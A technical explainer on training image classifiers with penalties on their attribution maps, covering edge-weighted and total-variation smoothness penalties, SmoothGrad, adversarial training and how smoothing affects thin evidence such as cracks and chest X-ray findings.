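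Most real cases lie in between, because the interior cue is usually less reliable. Suppose it equals the label plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. Without the edge penalty, the weights are 0.954 for the edge and 0.037 for the interior. The penalty of 0.09 changes them to 0.674 and 0.259, so the edge still determines the answer in most cases. The interior weight exceeds the edge weight only when the penalty is greater than 0.25, the variance of the noise. When the interior cue is noisier, the developer needs a larger penalty to shift the classifier away from the edge, and the classifier loses more accuracy on ordinary photographs.

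In this model, the weight on an edge is both the gradient and the model's reliance on that edge, so a smaller gradient always means less reliance. A deep network, however, can sometimes lower its attribution on edges without changing how it behaves.

### Has anyone tried it on images?

Nobody appears to have published a test that measures how much an image classifier relies on edges after training with an edge-weighted penalty. Attribution penalties go by many names, so such a test could exist under a different description.

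The nearest published experiment trained a classifier's gradients towards edges, not away from them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with an extra loss term that rewarded similarity between the class gradient and a map of squared edge strength. The term did not limit the gradient's size. The correlations in the table compare the logarithm of each pixel's gradient with the logarithm of its edge strength.

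| Training | Accuracy, unaltered photographs | Accuracy, attacked photographs | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty on all pixels | 77.78 | 51.58 | +0.56 |
| Training on attacked images | 77.20 | 56.16 | +0.56 |
| Gradients pulled towards edges | 76.80 | 35.02 | +0.61 |

Pulling gradients towards edges gave the network more than 60 per cent of the robustness that training on attacked images gave it. Pushing gradients away from edges might therefore make a robust network less robust. The first row shows that an ordinary network has no such robustness to lose.

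The negative correlation in that row is a more immediate difficulty, because it means that input gradients in this ordinary network were larger in flat areas than on edges. A penalty on input gradients at edge pixels would then target gradients that are already small and miss the largest ones. The bright outlines that worry the developer may come from methods that multiply the gradient by the image. If so, the penalty would have to use one of those methods to have large values to reduce.

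The choice of attribution can decide the outcome in the other direction too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got their result with the gradient of a class score. They couldn't get good results by aligning either the gradient of the loss or the largest absolute gradient across the colour channels with edges.

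## What happens when a classifier is trained to have smooth attributions?

A smoothness penalty penalises differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't need an edge map as an edge-weighted penalty does. A bright outline is a sharp jump in the attribution map, so penalising jumps might dim it as a side effect. Researchers have trained image classifiers with smoothness penalties, though not for the purpose of suppressing edges.

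### Smoothing a finished map

A developer who only wants a cleaner picture can smooth the map after training. A Gaussian blur replaces each value in the map with a weighted average of the values around it. SmoothGrad instead averages the maps $M$ of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the usual $\sigma$ as 10 to 20 per cent of the difference between the image's highest and lowest pixel values.

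Blurring and SmoothGrad treat edges quite differently. The table compares them on the earlier row of pixels 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with the filter $(-1,0,1)$ and a bias of 0.5. It shows the input gradient, the SmoothGrad average with 15 per cent noise, and a simple blur that averages each gradient with its two neighbours.

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
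| SmoothGrad | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Blur | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

SmoothGrad leaves the edge almost unchanged, because noise this weak rarely switches a unit on or off, while the blur spreads the edge out. Neither changes the network, so erasing the step from the image would change its output by exactly as much as before.

Processing a map after it is computed can also make it less accurate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that SmoothGrad describes the network's behaviour at the image itself slightly less precisely than the plain gradient does. In one example from *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024), thinning out a finished map lowered its fidelity score by more than 82 per cent.

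Adding noise during training, unlike adding it afterwards, changes the classifier's weights. Smilkov and colleagues report in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that either kind of noise makes the attribution maps cleaner, and that using both makes them cleanest.

### A penalty on differences between neighbours

Erion and colleagues, whose 2019 preprint appeared in a journal in 2021, put the smoothness into the training loss. Their pixel penalty is the total variation of the attribution maps, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values:

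$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}}=\sum_\ell\sum_{i,j}\left|\phi^\ell_{i+1,j}-\phi^\ell_{i,j}\right|+\left|\phi^\ell_{i,j+1}-\phi^\ell_{i,j}\right|$$

Here $\phi^\ell_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of training image $\ell$, computed with expected gradients.

The absolute values correspond to a prior belief about the differences. Suppose that each difference $d$ comes from a Laplace distribution centred on zero:

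$$p(d)=\frac{\lambda}{2}e^{-\lambda|d|},\qquad -\log p(d)=\lambda|d|-\log\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Minimising the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the total variation then amounts to finding the most probable network, given the data and this belief. The equivalence is only approximate, because the differences around any square of four pixels must sum to zero and so can't be independent. A Gaussian prior would penalise squared differences, so one jump of 4 would add as much to the penalty as sixteen jumps of 1. Under the Laplace prior, it adds only as much as four. The Laplace prior therefore tolerates an occasional sharp jump better, though it still penalises outlines and thin features.

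As with the edge-weighted penalty, a network could lower the smoothness penalty by shrinking all its attributions. The map 0, 4, 0, 4 has a total variation of 12, while the map 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4 has the same pattern but a total variation of 1.2. Erion and colleagues therefore divide each map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty. Both maps then have a penalty of 6, while the smoother map 0, 0, 4, 4 has a penalty of 2, so the network has to change the pattern to lower the penalty.

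To choose $\lambda$, they tried twenty values from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-1}$, one for each power of ten. They kept the value that gave the smoothest maps while test accuracy stayed within 10 per cent of the ordinary network's, then repeated the choice with a limit of 1 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the two limits led to 0.001 and 0.0001. Accuracy collapsed to chance at the next value up, 0.01. Because they used test accuracy to choose $\lambda$, the reported accuracies are probably slightly too high.

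### The experiments and their cost

For CIFAR-10, Erion and colleagues trained a VGG-16 from scratch on slightly shifted and rotated images. For MNIST, they used a small network with two convolutional layers. For ImageNet, they continued training a pretrained VGG-16 with the penalty, doubling $\lambda$ for the last part. The table gives accuracy as a fraction.

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Without penalty | With penalty |
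|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 per cent limit | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 per cent limit | 0.0001 | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| MNIST, 1 per cent limit | 0.01 | 0.9925 | 0.9836 |
| ImageNet, 1 pass through the data | 0.00001 | 0.709 | 0.699 |
| ImageNet, 1.25 passes | 0.00001, then 0.00002 | 0.709 | 0.674 |

The share of misread MNIST digits more than doubled, from 0.75 to 1.64 per cent, although accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the comparison is with the original network, not with one given the same extra training without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused all of the drop in accuracy.

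The benefit appeared when Erion and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images. They trained five networks for each method, each from a different random start. With the 10 per cent limit on CIFAR-10, the penalised networks were more than twice as accurate as the ordinary ones at high noise levels, but the gain was modest with the 1 per cent limit.

Erion and colleagues also applied the same smoothness penalty to raw input gradients. With the looser limit on CIFAR-10, this version was less robust to noise than the expected-gradients version. With the stricter limit it did about as well, and on MNIST they again describe the two as similar. The evidence for preferring expected gradients therefore comes mainly from the looser limit on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by eight points.

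### Did these networks rely less on edges?

None of these experiments measured reliance on edges. Robustness to noise is a poor substitute, because a network can become more robust and produce smoother attribution maps while still relying on the same edge.

For example, a narrow linear detector on a row of four pixels could have the weights $(0,-2,2,0)$, and a wide one could have $(-1,-1,1,1)$. Their attributions are integrated gradients with a black baseline.

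| | Narrow detector | Wide detector |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the step 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Output for the flat row 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attributions for the step | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Total variation divided by standard deviation | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation of the output when pixel noise is 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The wide detector has the lower penalty and is less sensitive to noise, since it averages over more pixels. But both detectors' outputs drop to zero without the step. A bird classifier could respond to a smoothness penalty in the same way, by comparing a wider strip of feathers with a wider strip of water. It could also use the colour of the plumage, which would reduce its reliance on the outline. The published results fit either possibility.

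Noise robustness can even go with a stronger preference for shape, as it did in the stylised networks of Geirhos and colleagues.

The attribution maps weakly suggest that outlines remained important. Erion and colleagues report that the smoother CIFAR-10 and MNIST maps often showed the object's structure better, and that the ImageNet maps became sharper. The ImageNet maps were clearer with expected gradients, integrated gradients and raw gradients, which they take as a sign that the network itself had changed. That seems right, but these are impressions from a few pictures, and a changed network might use edges more, less or just as much.

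### Penalising the size of gradients

In this literature, "smooth gradients" often means gradients with fewer extreme values, which is not the sense used here. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised input gradients during training to make networks harder to fool. A thesis that covers the same work, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), gives the underlying hypothesis that a network with smooth gradients should be both easier to interpret and harder to attack.

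The usual penalty of this kind, the sum of squared gradients, does not depend on where the large gradients are. The gradients 0, 4, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 4, 4 both give a penalty of 32, although their total variation differs. A network can therefore keep the penalty low even when its large gradients form a thin outline.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their networks resisted adversarial images made to fool other networks. When an attack did succeed, people tended to find the mistake more reasonable. They also judged the gradients more interpretable. None of these evaluations tested whether the networks relied on edges.

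Other researchers have trained networks so that the gradient changes little when the image changes slightly. This is smoothness between similar images rather than neighbouring pixels. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022) describes a common measure of it, the distance between the gradients before and after the change. As with total variation, a network can reduce this distance just by shrinking its gradients, so the paper adds a term that compares only the gradients' directions.

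### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Gong and colleagues get structured maps without putting a gradient penalty in the loss at all. Their starting point is adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

For a small change, the loss rises by about $\sum_i\delta_ig_i$, where $g_i$ is the loss gradient at pixel $i$. The worst change moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives

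$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\sum_i\delta_ig_i=\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

If two pixels have gradients of 3 and −1, changing each by $\epsilon=0.1$ in the direction that increases the loss raises it by about $0.1 \times (3 + 1) = 0.4$. Training on the altered image is therefore roughly equivalent to adding a penalty on absolute gradients, which tends to leave a few large values and many near zero. The software computes the change first and then trains on the altered image as usual, so it needs no second derivative.

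Gong and colleagues obtained other penalties by limiting the changes in other ways. One of these penalties groups pixels into patches and encourages the network to use few patches. They trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, and measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is zero when all pixels have equal attribution and higher when a few pixels have most of it.

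| Training | Sparsity (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.53 | 89.04 |
| Absolute gradients, $\epsilon=0.01$ | 56.73 | 90.46 |
| Absolute gradients, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 62.04 | 84.13 |
| Absolute gradients, $\epsilon=0.10$ | 65.53 | 78.85 |
| Patches, $\epsilon=0.10$ | 50.07 | 86.83 |
| Patches, $\epsilon=1.00$ | 52.70 | 83.80 |

Gong and colleagues describe the accuracy losses as zero or minor, which is true of the mildest setting, but the network lost ten points at the sparsest. They also tried putting the gradient penalties directly into the loss, but the resulting maps lacked the structure they wanted, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. Their choice of settings may have been the problem, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a direct penalty to work on ImageNet.

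#### Where the gradients end up

This kind of training seems to move gradients towards edges. Gong and colleagues tested it on artificial images in which they knew which regions distinguished the classes. An ordinary ResNet-34 had its clearest attributions on regions that only showed where the object was. After adversarial training, the distinguishing regions were brighter, "especially on the boundaries". *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) also reports that gradients look like noise in ordinary networks but line up with edges and other visible features after adversarial training. Both results are descriptions of pictures, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured correlations on ImageNet that show the same shift.

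*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers a possible reason. It finds that attacked images stay closer to realistic ones when the network has had adversarial training. The gradient points from the original image towards the attacked one, so for such a network it should resemble the difference between two realistic images. Realistic images of a duck vary a lot in where its outline falls, which might be why the gradient is large there.

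A developer who chose adversarial training to get a tidier attribution map could therefore get one with a brighter outline. That map might also show more accurately what the network relies on, if the network had learned to use the outline instead of faint patterns that people can't see.

#### Aiming the changes at chosen pixels

Gong and colleagues also derive a weighted version, which could be useful for an edge-weighted penalty. If $a_i$ is the weight of pixel $i$, the training image changes by $\delta_i=2\epsilon a_ig_i$, and the corresponding penalty is

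$$\epsilon\sum_ia_ig_i^2$$

The weights came from recordings of where experts looked when identifying birds, so pixels the experts ignored got a high weight. The pixels experts looked at most got a negative weight to encourage larger gradients. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in the two maps rose from 33.42 to 50.62 per cent, while accuracy fell from 67.58 to 64.99 per cent.

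The same method, using an edge map as the weights, would train the classifier on images whose edge pixels had been changed in the most damaging direction. This would approximate the edge-weighted penalty of the previous section without computing the second derivative. Gong and colleagues didn't try this.

### Curvature and maps that stay the same

The most recent work in this line, from March 2026, is about stability. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse a model with a single layer, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. Its input gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. When the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, only the factor $H'$ changes, and it can't change faster than the curvature $H''$ allows. This leads to the bound

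$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le\Big(\sup_z|H''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

For instance, if the curvature never exceeds 0.25, the weight vector has length 2, and the image moves by 0.1, the gradient can change by at most $0.25\times4\times0.1=0.1$. Integrated gradients have a similar bound, with extra terms for the slope of $H$ and the distance from the baseline.

The bound doesn't stop the model from relying on edges. In this model the gradient is always a multiple of the same weights $w$, so its pattern across the image is fixed and only its strength and possibly its sign can change. A pure edge detector with low curvature would therefore have a stable attribution map that shows only edges. The bound also doesn't cover ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* had already argued that reducing curvature alone doesn't make attributions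 robust.

The experiments go beyond the single-layer model. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs the layer's feature maps $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G$, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G(A)\big)$$

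The sum still includes the original $A$, so sharp edge responses can pass through the block unchanged. In the table, instability measures how much the input gradient changes relative to the change in the network's output, and lower is better.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
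| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| ImageNette, instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable. The smoothing block restored some of the lost stability on two datasets but almost none on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network remained the most stable on all three. On another measure, how similar the maps stayed when the images were noisy, the ordinary network did worst and the smoothed networks did best.

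Bhusal and colleagues also showed attribution maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 after adversarial training with smoothing. Some complained that the maps from adversarially trained networks missed structure around the object. The students trusted the networks with tidier maps more, even though these were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Maps that follow an object's outline may also be popular largely because they look tidy.

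### Training gradients to look like guided backprop

Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, chose a specific picture for the gradient to imitate. At each training step they compute the ordinary input gradient $\delta$ of the loss and the guided backprop version $\delta_G$, and reward a similar direction:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_C-\lambda\,\frac{\langle\delta,\delta_G\rangle}{\|\delta\|_2\,\|\delta_G\|_2}$$

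Here $\mathcal L_C$ is the classification loss. The software treats $\delta_G$ as a fixed target. Each training step takes as many passes through the network as it would with a gradient penalty.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, accuracy fell from 73.42 to 72.86 per cent for a ResNet-18 and rose from 59.43 to 62.36 per cent for a MobileNet-V2. The input gradients looked slightly less noisy. To score the maps, Torres Figueroa and colleagues kept the parts of each image where the map was bright, blacked out the rest, and measured how much the probability of the class fell. With Grad-CAM maps from the ResNet-18, the average drop shrank from 30.16 to 28.09 per cent. The results hardly changed as $\lambda$ varied from 0.001 to 10, so it isn't clear how much effect the extra term had.

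The target is very probably edge-like, given how guided backprop performed in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that guided backprop partly reconstructs the image, in a way unrelated to the network's decision. Because guided backprop emphasises edges, *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) had to modify it to show that a network used pixels far from any edge.

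Torres Figueroa and colleagues didn't compare their gradients with an edge map before and after training, so the size of any shift towards edges is unknown. But a developer who wants the duck's outline to fade from the gradients would be training the network towards the wrong result.

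## What does smoothing cost when the evidence is thin or isolated?

On an attribution map, the outline of a duck and a crack in a concrete wall can both appear as a bright line about one pixel wide. A smoothness penalty is computed from the map alone, so it discourages both. A bird classifier can still use plumage without the outline, but the crack may be the only evidence available to a wall-inspection classifier.

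### Perimeter over area

The cost of a thin feature can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose the attribution is the same on every pixel of some region and zero elsewhere. If the region has $A$ pixels and the total attribution is $M$, each pixel has $M/A$. The map changes only at the region's border, where it jumps by $M/A$ across every pixel side. With $P$ pixel sides in the perimeter, and a region that doesn't touch the edge of the image, the total variation is

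$$\mathrm{TV}=P\cdot\frac{M}{A}=M\,\frac{P}{A}$$

The table applies this to six regions. Its last column is for the version of the penalty that divides each map by its standard deviation.

| Region | Pixels $A$ | Perimeter $P$ | Total variation | $P/\sqrt A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled 16 by 16 square | 256 | 64 | 0.25M | 4 |
| One-pixel outline of that square | 60 | 120 | 2.0M | 15.5 |
| Filled 4 by 4 square | 16 | 16 | 1.0M | 4 |
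| 1 by 16 line | 16 | 34 | 2.125M | 8.5 |
| Single pixel | 1 | 4 | 4M | 4 |
| 16 separate pixels | 16 | 64 | 4M | 16 |

The outline has a long perimeter because it has both an outer border (64) and an inner one (56). Spreading the same attribution over the whole square cuts the penalty to an eighth, which is what a developer who dislikes bright outlines would want. But the line's penalty is slightly higher than the outline's, so regularisation strong enough to discourage the outline will discourage a crack about equally.

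The penalty also depends on the crack's direction. If the crack runs diagonally and its pixels touch only at their corners, the total variation is 4M. Turning the camera by 45 degrees could therefore nearly double the penalty on the same crack.

### Shrinking the whole map

A network might reduce the penalty by shrinking all its attributions. With integrated or expected gradients, completeness makes this harder, because $M$ can fall only if the output moves closer to the baseline output.

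A network could still lower the penalty by dividing all its class scores by ten, which would divide the attributions by ten and leave the top-scoring class the same. The classification loss discourages this because the probabilities become less confident, but a strong penalty could outweigh it. Dividing each map by its standard deviation, as Erion and colleagues do, prevents the network from lowering the penalty this way.

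The division also changes which shapes are expensive. For a region that covers a small part of an image with $N$ pixels, the standard deviation is roughly $(M/A)\sqrt{A/N}$, so the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{\text{standard deviation}}\approx\sqrt N\,\frac{P}{\sqrt A}$$

A square now receives the same penalty at any size, from a single pixel to a large block. This version therefore doesn't put a small round lesion at a disadvantage, but it still penalises long or scattered evidence more heavily. Sixteen separate pixels, which could stand for microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits seen as specks on a mammogram), receive four times the penalty of a square. A straight crack of 60 pixels has a penalty of 15.8, almost the same as the 60-pixel outline.

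$M$ has dropped out of the formula as well. If the crack is the only evidence in the image, relying on it less doesn't lower the penalty, but adding smoother evidence from elsewhere does. Suppose most of the cracked walls in the training photographs are also damp. The dark, damp area is broad, so a network that used it would have a smoother map, and the smoothness penalty would favour a shortcut. The same could happen with the birds, where the broadest smooth area is often the lake.

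### The same effect in image denoising

Total variation was a tool for cleaning noisy images long before anyone applied it to attribution maps. The standard method takes a noisy image $u_0$ and looks for the image $u$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|u-u_0\|^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(u)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Strong, Aujol and Chan, in *Scale recognition, regularization parameter selection, and Meyer's G norm in total variation*, define the scale of a feature as its area divided by its perimeter, and give the change in its brightness as

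$$\delta=\frac{\alpha}{\text{scale}}=\alpha\,\frac{P}{A}$$

The formula is exact for features such as discs of constant brightness and approximate for most others. In the experiments, the corners of squares and the ends of bars lost slightly more than it predicts.

Making a thin feature longer does very little to protect it from smoothing. Strong and colleagues point out that a square of $k$ by $k$ pixels has the same scale as an endless strip of width $k/2$. A one-pixel-wide crack of any length therefore has a scale no larger than that of a 2 by 2 square.

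The loss also doesn't depend on a feature's initial contrast, so faint features disappear first. With $\alpha=0.2$ and distances measured in pixels, the 16 by 16 square loses 0.05 units of brightness and the 1 by 16 line loses 0.425. A line that starts 1 unit brighter than its surroundings therefore keeps more than half of its contrast, but one that starts only 0.4 units brighter vanishes. A square that starts 0.4 units brighter is still 0.35 units brighter afterwards.

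A toy classifier follows the same rule when the penalty doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let its output $s$ come entirely from one region and let the correct output be 1. By completeness with a baseline output of zero, the total attribution is $s$, so training minimises

$$\tfrac12(1-s)^2+\alpha\,\frac{P}{A}\,s$$

The minimum is at $s=1-\alpha P/A$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\alpha=0.2$, the output is 0.95 for the large square, 0.8 for the small square, 0.575 for the line and 0.2 for the single pixel. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.25 reduces the output for the single pixel to zero, while the large square still gives 0.94. A real network can respond in more ways, since it uses the same weights for every image and can use other evidence.

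Total variation would dim the bright outline on an attribution map, even though it is known for preserving edges. *Variational Denoising of Partly-Textured Images by Spatially Varying Constraints*, by Gilboa, Sochen and Zeevi, describes the sharpness and position of edges as well preserved, while textures and certain details often suffer. The edges in that description are borders between two broad areas. The outline is a thin strip with dark on both sides, which makes it a detail. Total variation would therefore dim a line drawn around an empty duck but leave a crisp border around a filled-in one.

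### Hidden from the viewer or lost to the classifier

Blurring a finished map also weakens thin features most. Suppose a developer replaces each value with the average of the 5 by 5 square around it. The centre of a wide block keeps its full value because all 25 values are the same. A one-pixel line drops to 20 per cent because only 5 of the 25 values are bright, and a lone pixel drops to 4 per cent.

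Blurring spreads the line's attribution over a faint band five pixels wide, but the total stays the same away from the image's border. Rescaling the colours makes the band easy to see again if the crack is the only bright thing on the map. If the map also has a wide bright block, say over a patch of damp, the viewer may see the block and miss the crack.

This error affects only the person looking at the map, who can still find the crack in the unblurred version. But if a training penalty has made the classifier ignore cracks, the score itself is wrong, and changing how the map is displayed won't recover the evidence.

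The network could try to keep using the crack by widening its detector, as it could with the step between feathers and water. Widening made the step detector less sensitive to noise, but it makes a crack detector more sensitive. Suppose a crack is one pixel wide and 16 pixels long, with each pixel 1 unit darker than the wall and pixel noise of 0.1. A linear detector that adds up the darkness of those 16 pixels gives a signal of 16 with noise of 0.4. Adding up a strip five pixels wide gives the same signal but raises the noise to 0.89, because the extra 64 pixels add noise but no signal.

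Widening the detector smooths the input gradient but may not lower the penalty. In a linear model, expected gradients are zero wherever a pixel equals its average over the training images. If intact concrete is always the same grey, the extra pixels covered by a wider detector get zero attribution, so the attribution is exactly as thin as the crack, whatever the detector's width.

### Small findings on chest X-rays

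In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how well attribution maps locate small and irregular findings. They trained sets of 30 networks to recognise findings on chest X-rays and applied seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test images as the reference, and three others outlined them independently to show how closely people agree.

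The researchers turned each map into a region by keeping the values above a threshold. They scored the region by overlap, which is the area it shares with the correct outline divided by their combined area. They also recorded a hit rate, the fraction of maps whose brightest pixel fell inside the correct outline. They counted only images in which the network had detected the finding, so that missed diagnoses didn't lower the scores.

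According to the preprint, Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, but its overlap was still 26.6 per cent below the radiologists' on average over the ten findings. The gap was larger for findings that were small or had complex shapes, and was 76.2 per cent for lung lesions. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists by 56.1 per cent on consolidation, a cloudy area that can fill much of a lung.

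The networks recognised support devices, which include tubes and wires, very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. Yet the overlap was only 0.163, and the brightest pixel landed on the device only 35.7 per cent of the time. Each cell of the Grad-CAM map covers 32 by 32 pixels of the input here, which is too coarse to show a thin tube. The simplest reading is that the map hid evidence the networks were using. But the networks could also have recognised the devices by something nearby, and Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the network or the attribution method is at fault.

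These results show that a classifier can be highly accurate even when the attribution map localises a thin object poorly, so a bad map doesn't prove that the classifier has stopped recognising the object. They don't measure any harm from a smoothness penalty, because the smoothing came from the attribution method rather than from training.

A good average accuracy can hide losses on particular findings. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a newer patch-based classifier for chest X-rays and compares it with an ordinary network, EfficientNetV2-S. On the ten findings in the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, the average AUROC was 0.907 for the patch-based network and 0.908 for the ordinary one. On all 14 categories in the dataset, it was 0.902 against 0.911. These averages imply that the patch-based network scored about 0.03 lower on average across the four categories missing from the benchmark, which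 account for most of the overall difference. One of the four is fractures, which are often thin lines, but the averages can't show whether fractures caused the drop.

Erion and colleagues' accuracy figures for smoothness penalties are also averages over whole test sets. If 1 per cent of the images depend on a thin feature and the penalised network misclassifies all of them, overall accuracy falls by one point, about the loss they allowed at their stricter setting. Their handwritten digits consist of thin strokes, but they chose the penalty's strength by how much accuracy they were willing to lose, so a drop in accuracy on the digits can't be attributed to thinness.

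A developer who inspects walls could test this by sorting held-out photographs of hairline cracks by crack width, then comparing accuracy at each width with and without the penalty. The comparison should include a penalty weak enough to leave accuracy on wide cracks unchanged, because the formula predicts that accuracy will fall first on narrow ones.

### Smoothing inside segments

One way to preserve the crack is to smooth attributions only within areas that belong together. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) does something like this to finished attribution maps. It divides the image into segments of similar colour, six times with different settings, and sums the integrated gradients in each segment. It then builds a region by repeatedly adding the segment with the most attribution per pixel.

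Kapishnikov and colleagues found that attributions summed over regions were more reliable than those of single pixels. Their example is a smooth function of two pixels with a sharp peak. At the peak, changing either pixel lowers the output steeply, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel an attribution of zero because of how the function behaved along the path far from the peak.

The method's settings suit objects better than cracks. It ignores segments of fewer than 20 pixels, so the 1 by 16 line would never get its own segment. It also widens every segment by 5 pixels to include the surrounding edges. A 1 by 40 crack would pass the size limit, but after widening it would make up less than a tenth of its segment, so the segment's attribution per pixel would fall.

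The same idea could be applied to the training loss by counting only the differences between neighbouring pixels in the same segment. In theory, this would discourage the outline without penalising a crack that has its own segment. An outline drawn just inside the border of the 16 by 16 square would incur a penalty of $56M/60 \approx 0.93M$ along its inner side, while the crack and the filled square would incur none.

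However, the result depends entirely on the segments. If the software merges a faint crack with the wall around it, the full penalty of 2.125M applies again, and the software is most likely to merge faint features. Smoothing within segments also wouldn't stop the bird classifier from relying on the contrast between the duck and the lake. A network that added up all the feather pixels and subtracted all the water pixels would have a perfectly smooth map within each segment, but its output would still change if the duck were on a lawn instead.

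### Weights that relax at edges

Segmentation makes a hard decision about where one area ends. A softer version reduces the penalty wherever the image itself changes sharply. With $x_i$ for the brightness of pixel $i$ and $\phi_i$ for its attribution, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}} e^{-\beta|x_i-x_j|}\,|\phi_i-\phi_j|$$

and a larger $\beta$ relaxes it more at edges. Suppose the weight is 0.1 across an edge and 1 elsewhere. Both sides of the crack are edges, so its cost falls from 2.125M to 0.21M. The outline of the square falls from 2.0M to 1.04M if the edge is perfectly sharp, because only its outer side gets the discount. In photographs, though, an edge is often spread over several pixels. If the weights relax across that whole width, both sides of the outline get the discount and its cost drops to 0.2M.

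The penalty then allows attribution to the duck's outline again, just as it does to the crack. An edge-weighted penalty does the opposite, since it acts most strongly at edges, where this one is weakest.

Gilboa and colleagues proposed a related remedy for denoising. They first separate the image into structure and fine detail, then use the detail layer to isolate noise and relevant texture, and vary the strength of the constraint across the image. A developer could likewise relax the smoothness penalty only where thin features matter, but would need to know where they are before training. That is possible with labelled cracks, but not if the classifier is supposed to find unexpected damage.

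### A cut-off matched to the size of the evidence

A developer who knows how wide the smallest real feature is can limit the penalty to anything narrower. *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) did this for networks that predict where certain proteins attach to a DNA sequence of about 1,000 letters. The proteins recognise short patterns called motifs, usually 6 to 20 letters long, but ordinary training often left attribution scattered over irrelevant single letters.

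Tseng and colleagues slightly smooth the input gradients along the sequence and take their Fourier transform, which splits them into waves of different frequencies. Let $\hat m_i$ be the share of the total magnitude at frequency $i$. The penalty is

$$1-\sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 up to a cut-off $T$ and falls gradually above it, so only rapid changes add to the penalty. Because the $\hat m_i$ are shares, shrinking all the network's gradients does not lower the penalty.

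The researchers set the cut-off frequency, $T$, by assuming that no motif is shorter than 6 or 7 letters. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, $T$ is near the 150th of 500 frequencies. A spike on one letter has equal magnitude at every frequency, so before any smoothing roughly 70 per cent of its total magnitude lies above the cut-off. A broad bump over a whole motif lies mostly below it. The motif's position makes no difference, and a single isolated motif isn't at a disadvantage.

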